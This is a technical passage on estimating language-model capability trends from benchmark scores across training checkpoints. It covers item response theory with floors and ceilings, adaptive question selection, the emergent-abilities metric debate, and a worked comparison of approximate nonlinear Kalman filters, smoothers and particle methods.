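Having the state-space model estimate the ceiling d from the same run rarely helps, because a plateau at 95% could mean either that the ceiling is 95% and capability is still rising, or that the ceiling is 100% and capability has stopped changing. Evidence about the ceiling has to come from checking the answer key or from other models' answers.

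Land and Bikel used a separate floor and ceiling for each question, with answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks. When strong models keep missing the answer marked correct in the key, a fit without a ceiling makes the question look very hard or poor at telling models apart. To find wrong keys, they fitted each question twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. Of 19,164 questions, 874 fitted better with a ceiling of 0, meaning that stronger models were less likely to give the keyed answer. GPT-5.4 weighed the judgements of several strong models and classed 81% of these 874 questions as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

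Educational testing has an older dispute about whether ceilings matter. In 1981, Barton and Lord re-estimated the scores of thousands of students with ceilings of 0.99 and 0.98 and found the changes too small to matter in practice, as *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* (Jian, Dai and Deng, 2021) recounts. Later simulations showed larger errors when able students slipped on easy questions. In the paper's ten-question example, missing the easiest question lowers a student's estimated ability from 0.06 to −0.76. With a floor of 0.2 and a ceiling of 0.95, the estimate falls only from −0.13 to −0.19.

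The two findings are compatible because ignoring a ceiling of 0.98 shifts the estimate by 0.04 log-odds when true capability is 0, but by 0.76 when it is 4. Most students score near the middle of a test designed for them, whereas late checkpoints often score near the top of an old benchmark. Perception researchers have a similar problem with lapses of attention. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes fitting the lapse rate together with the rest of the curve, so that a few careless errors by trained observers don't distort the estimated threshold and slope.

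### Modelling each question

Item response theory gives every question i its own link:

P_i = c_i + (d_i − c_i) / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ − b_i)))

Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test, b_i is the difficulty of the question and a_i is its discrimination. Without a floor or ceiling, this is the two-parameter model, and a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The information in one answer is then a_i²P_i(1 − P_i), which reaches its maximum of a_i²/4 at that point. If answers are independent once θ is fixed, the information from different questions adds up. For equal discrimination, one question with a 50% chance of success gives about as much information as five with a 95% chance, or 25 with a 99% chance.

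Benchmarks run out of well-matched questions as models improve. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted the model to 12 language models and 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. Question difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. A question two units too easy provides 42% as much information as a matched one at a discrimination of 1, and 7% at a discrimination of 2. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the same questions now provide even less information about the best ones.

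*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus scored 91.3% and Qwen Plus 90.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the harder SuperGPQA, their scores differed by more than 20%. Differences in subject matter may explain some of that gap, but the near-tie on GPQA was clearly weak evidence of equal ability.

### Fluid Benchmarking

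Fluid Benchmarking, which Hofmann and colleagues published in September 2025, matches the questions to each checkpoint. For each benchmark, they fitted a two-parameter model to the results of 102 other language models, then held the question difficulties and discriminations fixed. Every checkpoint starts with the same question. After each answer, the procedure updates the ability estimate and picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability. It stops after a set number of questions. Early checkpoints mostly get easy questions, and later ones get harder ones.

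They compared the method with five published ways of choosing smaller or harder question sets, and with two simpler versions of their own. Both simpler versions use a random set of questions, but one scores it by accuracy and the other estimates ability from it. They measured variance as total variation, which is the sum of the absolute changes between neighbouring checkpoints divided by the net change over the run. A curve that rises steadily has a value near 1. They measured saturation by the rank correlation between training order and score, which falls when a curve stops rising. The averages cover six models and six benchmarks.

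| Method | Total variation, 100 questions | Total variation, 500 questions | Rank correlation, 100 questions | Rank correlation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random set, accuracy | 19.8 | 10.2 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Random set, ability | 17.8 | 10.9 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 6.1 | 4.9 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Choosing the questions accounts for most of the reduction in variance. Estimating ability from a random set barely reduces variance, and slightly increases it with 500 questions. Fluid Benchmarking also beat all five published methods. One of them, tinyBenchmarks, uses item response theory with a fixed set of 100 questions and had a total variation of 30.5.

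The exact ratios may be unreliable, because accuracy on the full benchmarks had a total variation of 23.8, more than twice that of 500 random questions, even though larger sets have less sampling noise. This is probably because total variation is divided by net gain, so a curve with almost no net gain gets an enormous value, and a few such curves can dominate the average. Rank correlation avoids this problem and doesn't change when the scale is stretched. In the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around a constant level, while the ability estimate from Fluid Benchmarking kept rising. Over the whole run, the rank correlation was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for the ability estimate.

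The method also avoids most questions with wrong answer keys, because these tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a set of 100 questions chosen by the method contained 0.01 known mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random set.

Matching questions to each checkpoint's ability keeps the observation noise roughly constant along the run, so R needs less correction near the ceiling. But checkpoints then answer different questions, so errors in the estimated difficulties no longer cancel when checkpoints are compared, and they can enter the trend. Picking the most informative questions also favours those whose discrimination the fit overestimated, which makes the standard error too small. Discrimination can be hard to estimate. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that it was the least stable parameter when the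 same questions appeared in different languages, and difficulty the most stable.

The approach also needs a supply of suitable questions. Hofmann and colleagues note that the questions none of the 102 models answered correctly all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is better than all 102 quickly reaches those questions, which the fitted model can't rank by difficulty.

### The scale of capability is a choice

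Answers to questions determine the order of abilities much better than the distances between them. Wallmark and Wiberg (2025), in *The Bit Scale*, explain that an analyst can replace θ with any increasing function of it and adjust the link to match. Every predicted probability stays the same, so data cannot distinguish the two versions, but the slopes and information curves change. Choosing the logistic link fixes the scale by convention.

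Wallmark and Wiberg propose a scale that adds up how much the uncertainty of each answer, measured in bits, changes as ability rises. For a question without guessing, uncertainty rises from 0 to 1 bit at a 50% chance of success and then falls back to 0, so the question adds 2 bits to the scale. This gives the scale a fixed unit, but its length depends on which questions are in the test. The table compares two gains on this scale and three others, for questions of equal difficulty.

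| Measure of the gain | From 50% to 84% | From 95% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 34 | 4 |
| Log-odds | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Bits per question | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Factor by which the error rate falls | 3.1 | 5 |

The first gain is far larger than the second in percentage points, equal in log-odds, and smaller as a proportional reduction in error rate. If each gain occurred between consecutive checkpoints, an analyst could call either one more abrupt, depending on the scale used.

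Progress that is steady on one version of the log-odds scale can speed up on another. On the half-easy, half-hard benchmark, where the chances of success start at 90% and 10%, raising ability θ by 2.2 and then by another 2.2 takes the average score from 50% to 74% to 95%. The log-odds of that average, x, rise by 1.07 and then by 1.86. A random walk with constant Q assumes that capability typically moves by the same amount everywhere on the chosen scale, so the choice of link also affects which movements count as unusual.

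Any increasing transformation of the capability scale preserves which of two checkpoints is more capable, and a flat stretch in true capability stays flat. Claims that progress sped up, slowed down or jumped depend on the scale, so they require a reason for preferring one.

### The argument over emergent abilities

Researchers in 2022 described emergent abilities as ones that small language models lack and large ones have, often with a sudden rise in between. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the metric could make the rise look sudden. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and an answer of L tokens counts only when all are right, then accuracy is roughly q^L. If q rises from 50% to 73% to 88%, in equal steps of 1 in log-odds, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3% to 21% to 53%. Progress appears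 to speed up when accuracy is measured in percentage points, but to slow down when it is measured in log-odds, where the gains are 2.1 and 1.5.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3 arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, and the sharp rises in score with model size became smooth. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models had some accuracy above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that annotators had marked as emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often tasks use those metrics.

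Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, answered that exact match is often what people care about, since 37 is no more useful than any other wrong answer to 15 + 23. He also pointed out that when the task is transliteration into phonetic symbols, even cross-entropy loss, a smooth metric, has a large kink. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the statistic that the 2023 paper used to screen for emergence. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

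A smooth metric must also measure the right quantity. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to the specific wrong options offered, as well as to the right one.

Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the argument on training checkpoints in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all stayed near 25% on MMLU until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer or with the Brier score, a squared error of the predicted probabilities. The Brier score improved earlier, but at first it was no better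 than the score from giving all four options equal probability.

This shows that all-or-nothing grading did not cause the threshold, but it doesn't show a jump in capability (x), because the probability of the correct answer has the same 25% floor. Under a link with that floor, a rise in x from −6 to −4 lifts the score by only about 1.2 points, so steady progress in x would also look like a flat stretch followed by a climb.

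In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models trained to add numbers, differing only in random seed, still fell into separate clusters under a continuous error measure. Changing the measurement scale can widen or narrow an empty gap between clusters, but it can't place runs inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics within single training runs. It leaves open which of these transitions reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

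## How do approximate filters and smoothers compute the trend?

The Kalman filter relies on every distribution being normal, and the logistic link breaks this at the update step. Suppose the filter predicts a checkpoint's capability with mean m and variance P, and the checkpoint then answers k of n questions correctly. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the updated density is, up to a constant,

ℓ(x) = kx − n log(1 + exp(x)) − (x − m)²/(2P)

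The first two terms come from the binomial distribution of the count, and the third comes from the prediction. The updated distribution is not normal, because the logarithm of a normal density is quadratic and the middle term is not. Its mean and variance are integrals without a closed form. Later checkpoints make this worse, because each new count multiplies the distribution by another factor of the same kind.

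Most practical methods replace the updated distribution with a normal one and then carry on as the Kalman filter does. For a random walk, the predict step stays exact, so only the update has to change. In the general form given by Särkkä, Hartikainen and colleagues (2015), in *On the relation between Gaussian process quadratures and sigma-point methods*, it requires the expected count μ, the variance S of the count, and the covariance C between the count and capability:

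K = C/S

m⁺ = m + K(k − μ)

P⁺ = P − K²S

Here m⁺ and P⁺ are the updated mean and variance. Deisenroth and Ohlsson show that the common Gaussian filters differ only in how they compute such means and covariances.

We can compare the methods on an example where the prediction has mean 0 and variance 1/16, and the checkpoint gets 220 of 400 questions right. The score is 55%, or 0.20 in log-odds. The prediction's standard deviation is 0.25 log-odds, about three times the steady-state value in the running example. It might be this large early in a run.

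### The extended Kalman filter

The extended Kalman filter replaces the link with its tangent at the predicted mean. Let p be the chance of a correct answer at x = m. The expected count there is np, and it rises by np(1 − p) per unit of log-odds. The binomial variance of the count is also np(1 − p). The three numbers are then

μ = np

C = P np(1 − p)

S = P [np(1 − p)]² + np(1 − p)

Putting them into the general update and simplifying gives

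1/P⁺ = 1/P + np(1 − p)

m⁺ = m + P⁺(k − np)

The first line adds the precision of the prediction to the Fisher information in the new score. In the example, p is 0.5, the expected number of correct answers is 200 and the information is 100. The updated precision is 16 + 100 = 116, so the variance is 0.0086 and the standard deviation is 0.093. The checkpoint got 20 more answers right than expected, so the mean rises by 20/116 to 0.172, which corresponds to an accuracy of 54.3%.

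Unlike the linear filter with a fixed R, this filter adjusts the noise to the predicted score. At a predicted 95%, the information would be 19 instead of 100, so the new score would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.25 to 0.17. But the updated variance still doesn't depend on the new count, so the standard deviation would still have been 0.093 if the checkpoint had got 300 questions right instead of 220.

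For a link with a floor or ceiling, the tangent has slope p′ = dp/dx, and the same steps lead to

1/P⁺ = 1/P + n(p′)²/(p(1 − p))

m⁺ = m + P⁺ p′(k − np)/(p(1 − p))

### The Laplace method

The Laplace method finds the peak of the updated density, called the mode, and fits a normal distribution there. Koyama, Castellanos Pérez-Bolde and colleagues (2010), in *Approximate Methods for State-Space Models*, apply it at every time step and call the result the Laplace-Gaussian filter. They use it to infer movement from the firing of neurons, but the steps are the same for benchmark scores:

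1. Predict the next state, as in the Kalman filter.
2. Find the x that maximises ℓ(x), usually by Newton's method starting from the predicted mean.
3. Use this x as the updated mean, and use −1/ℓ″(x), with the second derivative taken at the mode, as the updated variance.

Newton's method approximates ℓ by a parabola at the current guess and jumps to the top of the parabola. For the logistic link, one step is

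x_new = x + [k − np − (x − m)/P] / [np(1 − p) + 1/P]

with p evaluated at the current x. Starting at 0, the first step divides 20 by 116 and reaches 0.1724, exactly the mean from the extended filter. At that point the expected count is 217.2, so the top line of the fraction has shrunk from 20 to 0.04. The second step adds 0.0004, and a third changes nothing in the first four decimals. The mode is 0.1728, the curvature there is 115.3, and the standard deviation is 0.0931.

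Each Newton step is also a Kalman update. The tangent to the expected count at the current guess x reaches the observed count k at

z = x + (k − np)/(np(1 − p))

We can treat z as a working score in log-odds, with noise variance 1/(np(1 − p)). The linear Kalman update for this score gives the same result as the Newton step. In the example, the first working score is 0.2000, with variance 0.01. Linearising again at 0.1724 gives a working score of 0.2006, close to the log-odds of 55%. The Laplace method therefore repeats the extended filter's linearisation at successively better points, but each update starts from the original prediction. Starting from the updated estimate would count the same score twice.

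The mode and the mean differ when the distribution is skewed. Koyama and colleagues also describe a second-order version that approximates the mean as a ratio of two integrals, using Laplace's method for each. In the example, it moves the estimate from 0.1728 to 0.1731. For a state with d parts, this version takes about d times as long, because it needs a separate maximisation for each part.

With a plain logistic link, the log-likelihood ℓ is concave, so it has one peak and its curvature always gives a positive variance. Nickisch, Solin and Grigorievskiy (2018), in *State Space Gaussian Processes with Non-Gaussian Likelihood*, note that the precision each observation contributes is never negative when its log-likelihood is concave. A guessing floor can break this condition. For example, if the floor is 25%, the checkpoint gets 200 of 400 right, and the current guess is x = −4, the log-likelihood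 curves upwards at that point, with a second derivative of about 5.7. If the prediction's standard deviation is above 0.42, its precision is too small to offset this curvature, and Newton's step goes in the wrong direction. Replacing the curvature with the Fisher information, which can't be negative, avoids the problem.

### Sigma-point methods

A tangent describes the link at a single point, although the prediction allows for a range of capabilities. Sigma-point methods evaluate the link at several chosen points and compute μ, S and C from the results. The best known is the unscented Kalman filter. For a state with one part, it uses the predicted mean m and two points at m ± √((1 + κ)P). The middle point has weight κ/(1 + κ), and each outer point has weight 1/(2(1 + κ)). With the tuning parameter κ set to 2, the example has these points:

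| Capability x | Weight | Chance of a correct answer | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.433 | 1/6 | 0.393 | 157.4 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 0.500 | 200.0 |
| 0.433 | 1/6 | 0.607 | 242.6 |

The weighted mean of the expected counts is μ = 200, and their covariance with x is C = 6.15. The variance S = 704.5 is the sum of the variance of the expected counts across the points (606) and the average variance of the binomial noise around them (98.5). *Recursive Entropic Variational Inference for Nonlinear State-Space Models* (Abdulsamad, García-Fernández and Särkkä, 2025) uses this sum for observations whose noise depends on the state, as binomial noise does. The updated mean is 0.1747 and the standard deviation is 0.0935.

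The method amounts to fitting a straight line to the link by weighted least squares. In the example, the line rises by 98.5 correct answers per unit of log-odds, compared with 100 for the tangent, because the link flattens away from 50%. The same surplus of 20 answers therefore corresponds to a slightly larger rise in capability than it does with the tangent.

A fitted line also provides an estimate of its own error. Kullberg, Skoglund and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamically Iterated Filters* that using a tangent assumes the linearisation has no error, whereas a statistical fit can add the variance of the misfit to the observation noise. The misfit in the example is zero because the link is symmetric about 50% and the three points lie on one line. At a predicted 95% with the same variance, the expected score is 94.9%, and the misfit adds about 3% to the binomial variance.

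Other rules use more points or place them differently. Särkkä and colleagues show that many of them are equivalent to fitting a smooth random curve through the evaluated points and integrating it. The usual unscented rule needs 2d + 1 points for a state with d parts. But for benchmark scores, three can be enough even when the state includes a slope and a question-set offset, because the score depends on a single number, capability plus offset. The filter of Nickisch and colleagues updates that number first, then adjusts the rest of the state using its covariance with that number.

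Assumed density filtering matches moments after the update, without using a linear approximation. It computes the mean and variance of the updated density, usually by numerical integration, and continues with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

### One backward pass for all of them

In the forward pass, each of these filters produces a mean and a variance for every checkpoint. The Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoother uses the scores only through these means and variances, and its formulas otherwise depend only on the state equation, which is still linear. The same backward pass therefore works unchanged for the extended, Laplace and sigma-point filters.

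Continue the example with Q = 0.0025, and let the next checkpoint be the last of the run, with 228 correct answers, or 57%. The extended filter carries 0.1724 forward as its prediction, with variance 0.0086 + 0.0025 = 0.0111. It expects 217.2 correct answers and updates the mean to 0.2295. The smoother's share is

G = 0.0086/0.0111 = 0.775

so the smoothed estimate for the earlier checkpoint is

0.1724 + 0.775 × (0.2295 − 0.1724) = 0.217

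The later score raises the estimate from 54.3% to 55.4% and reduces its standard deviation from 0.093 to 0.072.

If the state equation were nonlinear, for example because expected progress slowed along a curve as capability rose, this pass would need an approximation too. The smoother would need the covariance between capability at neighbouring checkpoints, which a tangent or sigma points can approximate. Kullberg and colleagues designed their filter for nonlinear state equations. Most iterated filters improve only the linearisation of the observation equation, while theirs also takes a backward step and linearises the state equation again. A random walk's state equation is already linear, so linearising it again changes nothing.

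### Linearising again with the whole run

The forward filter linearises each checkpoint's link before it has seen any later scores. An iterated smoother can choose a better point by using the smoothed path:

1. Run a filter and smoother once to get a first path.
2. At every checkpoint, compute the working score and its variance from the tangent at the smoothed estimate.
3. Run the linear Kalman filter and backward pass on the working scores.
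4. Return to step 2 until the path stops changing.

For the logistic link, this procedure is Newton's method applied to all checkpoints at once. It maximises

Σ [k_t x_t − n log(1 + exp(x_t))] − Σ (x_t − x_(t−1))²/(2Q)

plus the logarithm of the prior density for the first state. The first sum rewards agreement with the scores, and the second penalises large movements between checkpoints. The result is the most probable path, and the last backward pass also supplies an approximate variance at each checkpoint. In the two-checkpoint example, linearising again at the smoothed estimate of 0.217 gives a working score of 0.2007 for the first checkpoint, so there is almost nothing left to correct.

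Helske and Vihola's software includes a Laplace approximation of this kind for counts and other non-normal observations. Hasantash and colleagues also estimated the most probable learning curves of their mice. They gave the first state a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 because the mice were new to the maze and had an even chance of choosing correctly.

The computing time for each pass grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Without the state-space form, an analyst could treat the whole curve as one Gaussian process, which is a joint normal distribution over its values at all times. Nickisch and colleagues point out that the time for the standard calculation then grows with the cube of the number of observations, while the Kalman form gives the same answer in linear time for suitable processes, including the continuous version of a random walk. Both methods take almost no time for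 20 checkpoints, but the difference matters for a system that records a success rate at every one of many thousands of training steps.

### Posterior linearisation

Posterior linearisation keeps this loop but replaces each tangent with a line fitted over the range where capability probably lies given all the scores. This range is narrower than the range of the prediction, and fitting over it makes the line accurate for the capability values that affect the estimate. *Posterior linearisation smoothing with robust iterations* (Lindqvist, Särkkä and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which each round chooses sigma points from the previous round's smoothed means and variances, fits new lines, and runs the smoother again.

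For the single update with 220 correct answers, the sigma-point filter fitted its line around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Posterior linearisation refits the line around the filter's estimate of 0.1747, with a standard deviation of 0.0935, then repeats the update from the original prediction. After a few rounds, the estimate settles at 0.1731, with a standard deviation of 0.0932.

The rounds don't always converge. Suppose a filter predicts a log-odds of 4, or 98%, with a standard deviation of 1, and the checkpoint then gets only 200 of 400 questions right, perhaps because the grading script can't read a new answer format. The peak of ℓ is at 0.04. But the tangent at 98% is so flat that accounting for 193 fewer correct answers than predicted takes a fall of 24 log-odds, even though the prediction pulls the estimate toward 4. The first Newton step lands at −19.9, the second lands at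 204, and later steps keep swinging from side to side. The extended filter stops after the first step, so it would report −19.9 with a standard deviation of 0.35. A more confident prediction prevents this. With the running example's steady-state prediction variance of 0.0064, the first step goes to 2.82 and the second changes it by only 0.04.

The usual fix is damping, which shortens a step when the full one doesn't improve the objective. A line search tries the full step first, then shorter ones until the objective improves. With halving, the search in this example rejects the estimates −19.9 and −7.95 and accepts −1.98, and later steps converge to 0.04. The Levenberg-Marquardt method instead adds a penalty for moving away from the previous estimate. It increases the penalty after a failed step and reduces it after a successful one.

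Lindqvist and colleagues build both versions for models with additive normal noise. For these models, iterated smoothing with tangents is the Gauss-Newton method, a variant of Newton's method that ignores the curvature of the link. They show that slightly modifying the state-space model produces the Levenberg-Marquardt penalty, so the ordinary smoother can compute the damped step. In their simulations, damping mattered most for smoothers that use tangents. Posterior linearisation was more robust without damping but needed more computation, and damping still helped it somewhat.

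### What recent variational smoothers add

A variational smoother chooses, among normal distributions for the whole path, the one closest to the exact smoothing distribution. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. For a single update, the best normal distribution has a mean μ and variance V that satisfy

k − n E[p] = (μ − m)/P

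1/V = 1/P + n E[p(1 − p)]

where E is the average over that same normal distribution. Laplace's method solves the same pair of equations, but with p taken at the mode instead of averaged. For counts with a logistic link, posterior linearisation satisfies them too, apart from the misfit of its line, which is negligible in the example. This is why the last two rows of the table agree.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
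|---|---|---|
| Extended filter | 0.1724 | 0.0928 |
| Laplace | 0.1728 | 0.0931 |
| Sigma points, κ = 2 | 0.1747 | 0.0935 |
| Posterior linearisation | 0.1731 | 0.0932 |
| Variational | 0.1731 | 0.0932 |

All five methods estimate the checkpoint's score at between 54.3% and 54.4%, so an analyst could use any of them for a score in the middle of the scale.

The smoother that Abdulsamad and colleagues introduced in 2025 mainly adds a limit on how far each round can move the distribution of the path, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The new distribution is a weighted compromise between the old one and the full update, and a search in each round picks the weight that keeps the step within the limit. Because the limit applies to whole distributions, it limits changes in the variances as well as the means. Computing time still grows in proportion to the length of the series.

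A test of the new smoother used a series of 4,096 readings from a sensor that outputs the cube of the state plus noise. Undamped posterior linearisation kept jumping between two solutions. Adding a Levenberg-Marquardt penalty reduced the jumps but ended with a worse fit than the new smoother, whose fit improved steadily. That improvement isn't guaranteed, because each step relies on a local approximation and the software accepts the step without checking the true objective.

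The method can also approximate the log-likelihood directly by a parabola, which helps when only the variance of the observations depends on the state. In a model of financial volatility, for example, the expected observation is always zero, so a line fitted to it is flat and posterior linearisation makes no use of the data. The parabola retained the information about volatility. Benchmark counts don't have this problem, since the expected count rises with capability.

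### Particle filters

A particle filter represents the distribution of capability by a large set of possible values, called particles, and needs no normal approximation. Svensson, Schön and Kok (2015), in *Nonlinear State Space Smoothing Using the Conditional Particle Filter*, describe the general algorithm. In its simplest form, the bootstrap filter, an analyst starts with perhaps 1,000 draws from the prior and repeats three operations:

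1. Propagate: add an independent normal step with variance Q to each particle.
2. Weight: give each particle a weight proportional to the binomial probability of the observed count.
3. Resample: draw 1,000 new particles with replacement, choosing each old one with a probability proportional to its weight.

When the count is 220, a particle at 0.20 has 7.4 times the weight of a particle at 0 and about 25,000 times the weight of one at −0.25. Resampling therefore copies the particles near 0.20 many times and drops nearly all of those far below zero. The mean of the weighted particles estimates capability, and their spread gives the uncertainty. An analyst can use any state equation that can be simulated and any link whose likelihood can be evaluated, including links with floors and ceilings.

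The particle filter's estimate varies randomly between runs. With 1,000 particles, the estimated mean in this update has a standard deviation of about 0.0035 across runs, which is more than the whole spread between the five methods in the table. Halving that standard deviation requires four times as many particles.

### Why the early part of the path collapses

If each particle keeps a record of its ancestors, the final particles give complete paths from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 20. These paths are in principle a sample from the smoothing distribution, but a poor one for the early checkpoints, because every resampling drops some lines of descent and copies others. Going back from the last checkpoint, more and more paths share the same ancestors. In an illustration by Svensson and colleagues, all the paths remaining after 40 steps had the same first 13 values.

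Using more particles slows the collapse. In the running example, the 1,000 final paths would descend from fewer than 100 of the original particles. The estimate at the first checkpoint would therefore use only those particles' values, while the estimate at the last checkpoint would still use all 1,000.

Backward simulation repairs this by building new paths from the stored particles. It picks a particle at the last checkpoint according to its weight. It then goes back one checkpoint and picks a particle there with probability proportional to

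weight × density of the step from that particle to the one already chosen

and continues to the start of the run. With a process standard deviation of 0.05, a particle 0.05 away from the chosen value keeps 61% of its weight in this choice, and one 0.15 away keeps about 1%. Each path can pass through any particle that fits, whether or not the forward filter kept its descendants. To draw M paths from N particles, the basic method does work proportional to N × M at each checkpoint. With 1,000 of each and 20 checkpoints, this comes to about 20 million comparisons, which is still manageable.

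A conditional particle filter reaches the smoothing distribution without a separate backward pass. The analyst starts with any path and runs a particle filter in which that path is one of the particles and always survives. At each checkpoint, the retained path may receive a new ancestor, chosen by the same rule of weight times step density, which replaces the early part of the path and keeps the later part. At the end, the analyst draws one complete path by weight and uses it as the retained path in the next run.

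After enough runs, the paths behave like draws from the smoothing distribution. Svensson and colleagues prove convergence as the number of runs grows, for any fixed number of particles above one, and demonstrate it with two particles on a series of 80 steps. K runs with N particles require computation proportional to K × N at each step. But successive paths resemble each other, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent paths. The first few also still reflect the arbitrary start.

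The retained path also guides the filter towards regions that only later data support. Svensson and colleagues construct a case with two routes, in which the one that looks better early on leads to a dead end around step 70. An ordinary filter concentrates its particles on that route before the data reveal the dead end, and backward simulation can use only those particles. With 50,000 particles for each smoother, the conditional filter placed a larger share of them on the route that the full data supported. A random walk with a plain logistic link can't have two competing routes, because its log-density is concave and has a single peak, but a guessing floor removes that guarantee.

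Particles can also correct a normal approximation instead of replacing it. Helske and Vihola use a Laplace approximation to guide a particle filter towards plausible paths, then weight each path by how much its exact likelihood differs from the approximate one. If the approximation is good, the weights are nearly equal and few particles are needed. Helske and Vihola consider approximate inference often good enough during model development, but strongly recommend this correction as a check on the final results.

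In the table, T is the number of checkpoints, N the number of particles, M the number of backward paths, and K the number of repeated runs. The computational requirements are for a state with one component.

| Method | What it assumes | What it returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended filter and smoother | Tangent at the prediction is accurate; normal state | Mean and variance at each checkpoint | T link evaluations, one backward pass |
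| Laplace filter and smoother | One clear peak at each update; nearly normal around it | Mode and curvature-based variance at each checkpoint | A few Newton steps per checkpoint, one backward pass |
| Iterated smoother with tangents | One clear peak for the whole path | Most probable path, with approximate variances | Several forward and backward passes; damping if steps overshoot |
| Sigma-point filter and smoother | Line fitted over the prediction is accurate; normal state | Mean and variance at each checkpoint | 3T link evaluations, one backward pass |
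| Posterior linearisation | Line fitted over the posterior is accurate; normal path | Mean and variance at each checkpoint | 3T link evaluations and two passes per round; damping if needed |
| Variational smoother (2025) | Normal path; local approximation holds within each step | Closest normal path it can find | Several rounds, each with a search for the step size |
| Particle filter | Enough particles where the likelihood is high | Weighted sample at each checkpoint; poor early paths | T × N |
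| Backward simulation | Forward particles cover the smoothed range | Independent paths, given the stored particles | T × N × M |
| Conditional particle filter | Enough runs to forget the starting path | Correlated sample of whole paths | T × N × K |

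## How large are the errors of the approximation?

For a checkpoint that scored 55%, the approximate filters gave nearly the same estimate. Their estimates differ widely when a checkpoint scores unexpectedly well near the ceiling. Suppose a filter predicts capability with mean 3 and variance 0.25 (a score of about 95%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds), and the checkpoint then answers all 400 questions correctly.

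| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Extended filter | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Sigma points, κ = 2 | 3.83 | 0.24 |
| Laplace | 4.32 | 0.33 |
| Variational | 4.35 | 0.33 |
| Numerical integration | 4.35 | 0.33 |

The last row is the reference because it is computed by summing the exact density over many closely spaced values. The extended filter's mean is 0.49 too low, which is more than twice its standard deviation. Its 95% interval, 3.44 to 4.28, has only about a 43% chance of containing the capability under the exact distribution.

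The estimate is low because it uses the tangent to the link at a capability of 3. Along this tangent, each unit of log-odds adds 18.1 correct answers, so the expected count reaches 400 at a capability of 4.05. Combining this value with the prediction lowers the estimate to 3.86. The real link flattens as capability rises, so the expected count is only 391.7 at 3.86 and stays below 400 at any finite capability.

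The interval is too narrow because the extended filter uses the Fisher information at 3, which is 18.1, while the information near 4.32 is only 5.2. The understated variance also makes the next update too small. If the following checkpoint gets all 400 right too, the extended filter rises to 4.14 and the Laplace filter to 4.71, so the gap grows from 0.46 to 0.57.

The likelihood of a perfect score is p^400, which always rises with capability and so has no maximum. It reaches 37% of its upper limit at a log-odds of 6, 87% at 8 and 98% at 10. Without the prediction, there would therefore be no estimate. The Laplace method finds a peak at 4.32 only because the prediction penalises distance from 3.

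### Why Kalman-type updates are overconfident

For any gain K, the variance after an update is

P⁺ = P − 2KC + K²S

where C is the covariance and S the variance from the general update. The usual form, P − K²S, follows only if K is exactly C/S. Jiang, Shi and Moura (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration*, point out that nonlinear filters approximate C and S but still use the short form, as if their gain were optimal. They prove that this tends to understate the variance when the errors in C and S average out to zero. Sigma points don't escape the problem, because the filter still fits its line before it sees the score.

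The overconfidence is worse when measurement noise is small, as it is on a benchmark with many questions, because the approximation error is then a larger share of the total. If the test had 4,000 questions and the checkpoint got them all right, the extended filter would give 4.03 with a standard deviation of 0.07, while the Laplace method would give 5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues propose approximating the measurement again after the update, putting the new C and S into the full formula, and undoing the update if it is harmful. In the 400-question example, recomputing the slope and noise at the updated mean of 3.86 raises the standard deviation from 0.21 to 0.34, close to the exact value. The mean does not change, so this step corrects the width of the interval but not its position.

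The short formula can also overstate the variance. Suppose the prediction is the same but the checkpoint gets 340 questions right, or 85%. The extended filter's estimate drops to 1.14, or 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.21. This is lower than both the prediction and the observed score. The Laplace method gives 1.83, or 86%, with a standard deviation of 0.14. On a chart of the training run, the extended filter would show a drop about twice as large, in percentage points, as the real one.

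### When the error is large and when it is negligible

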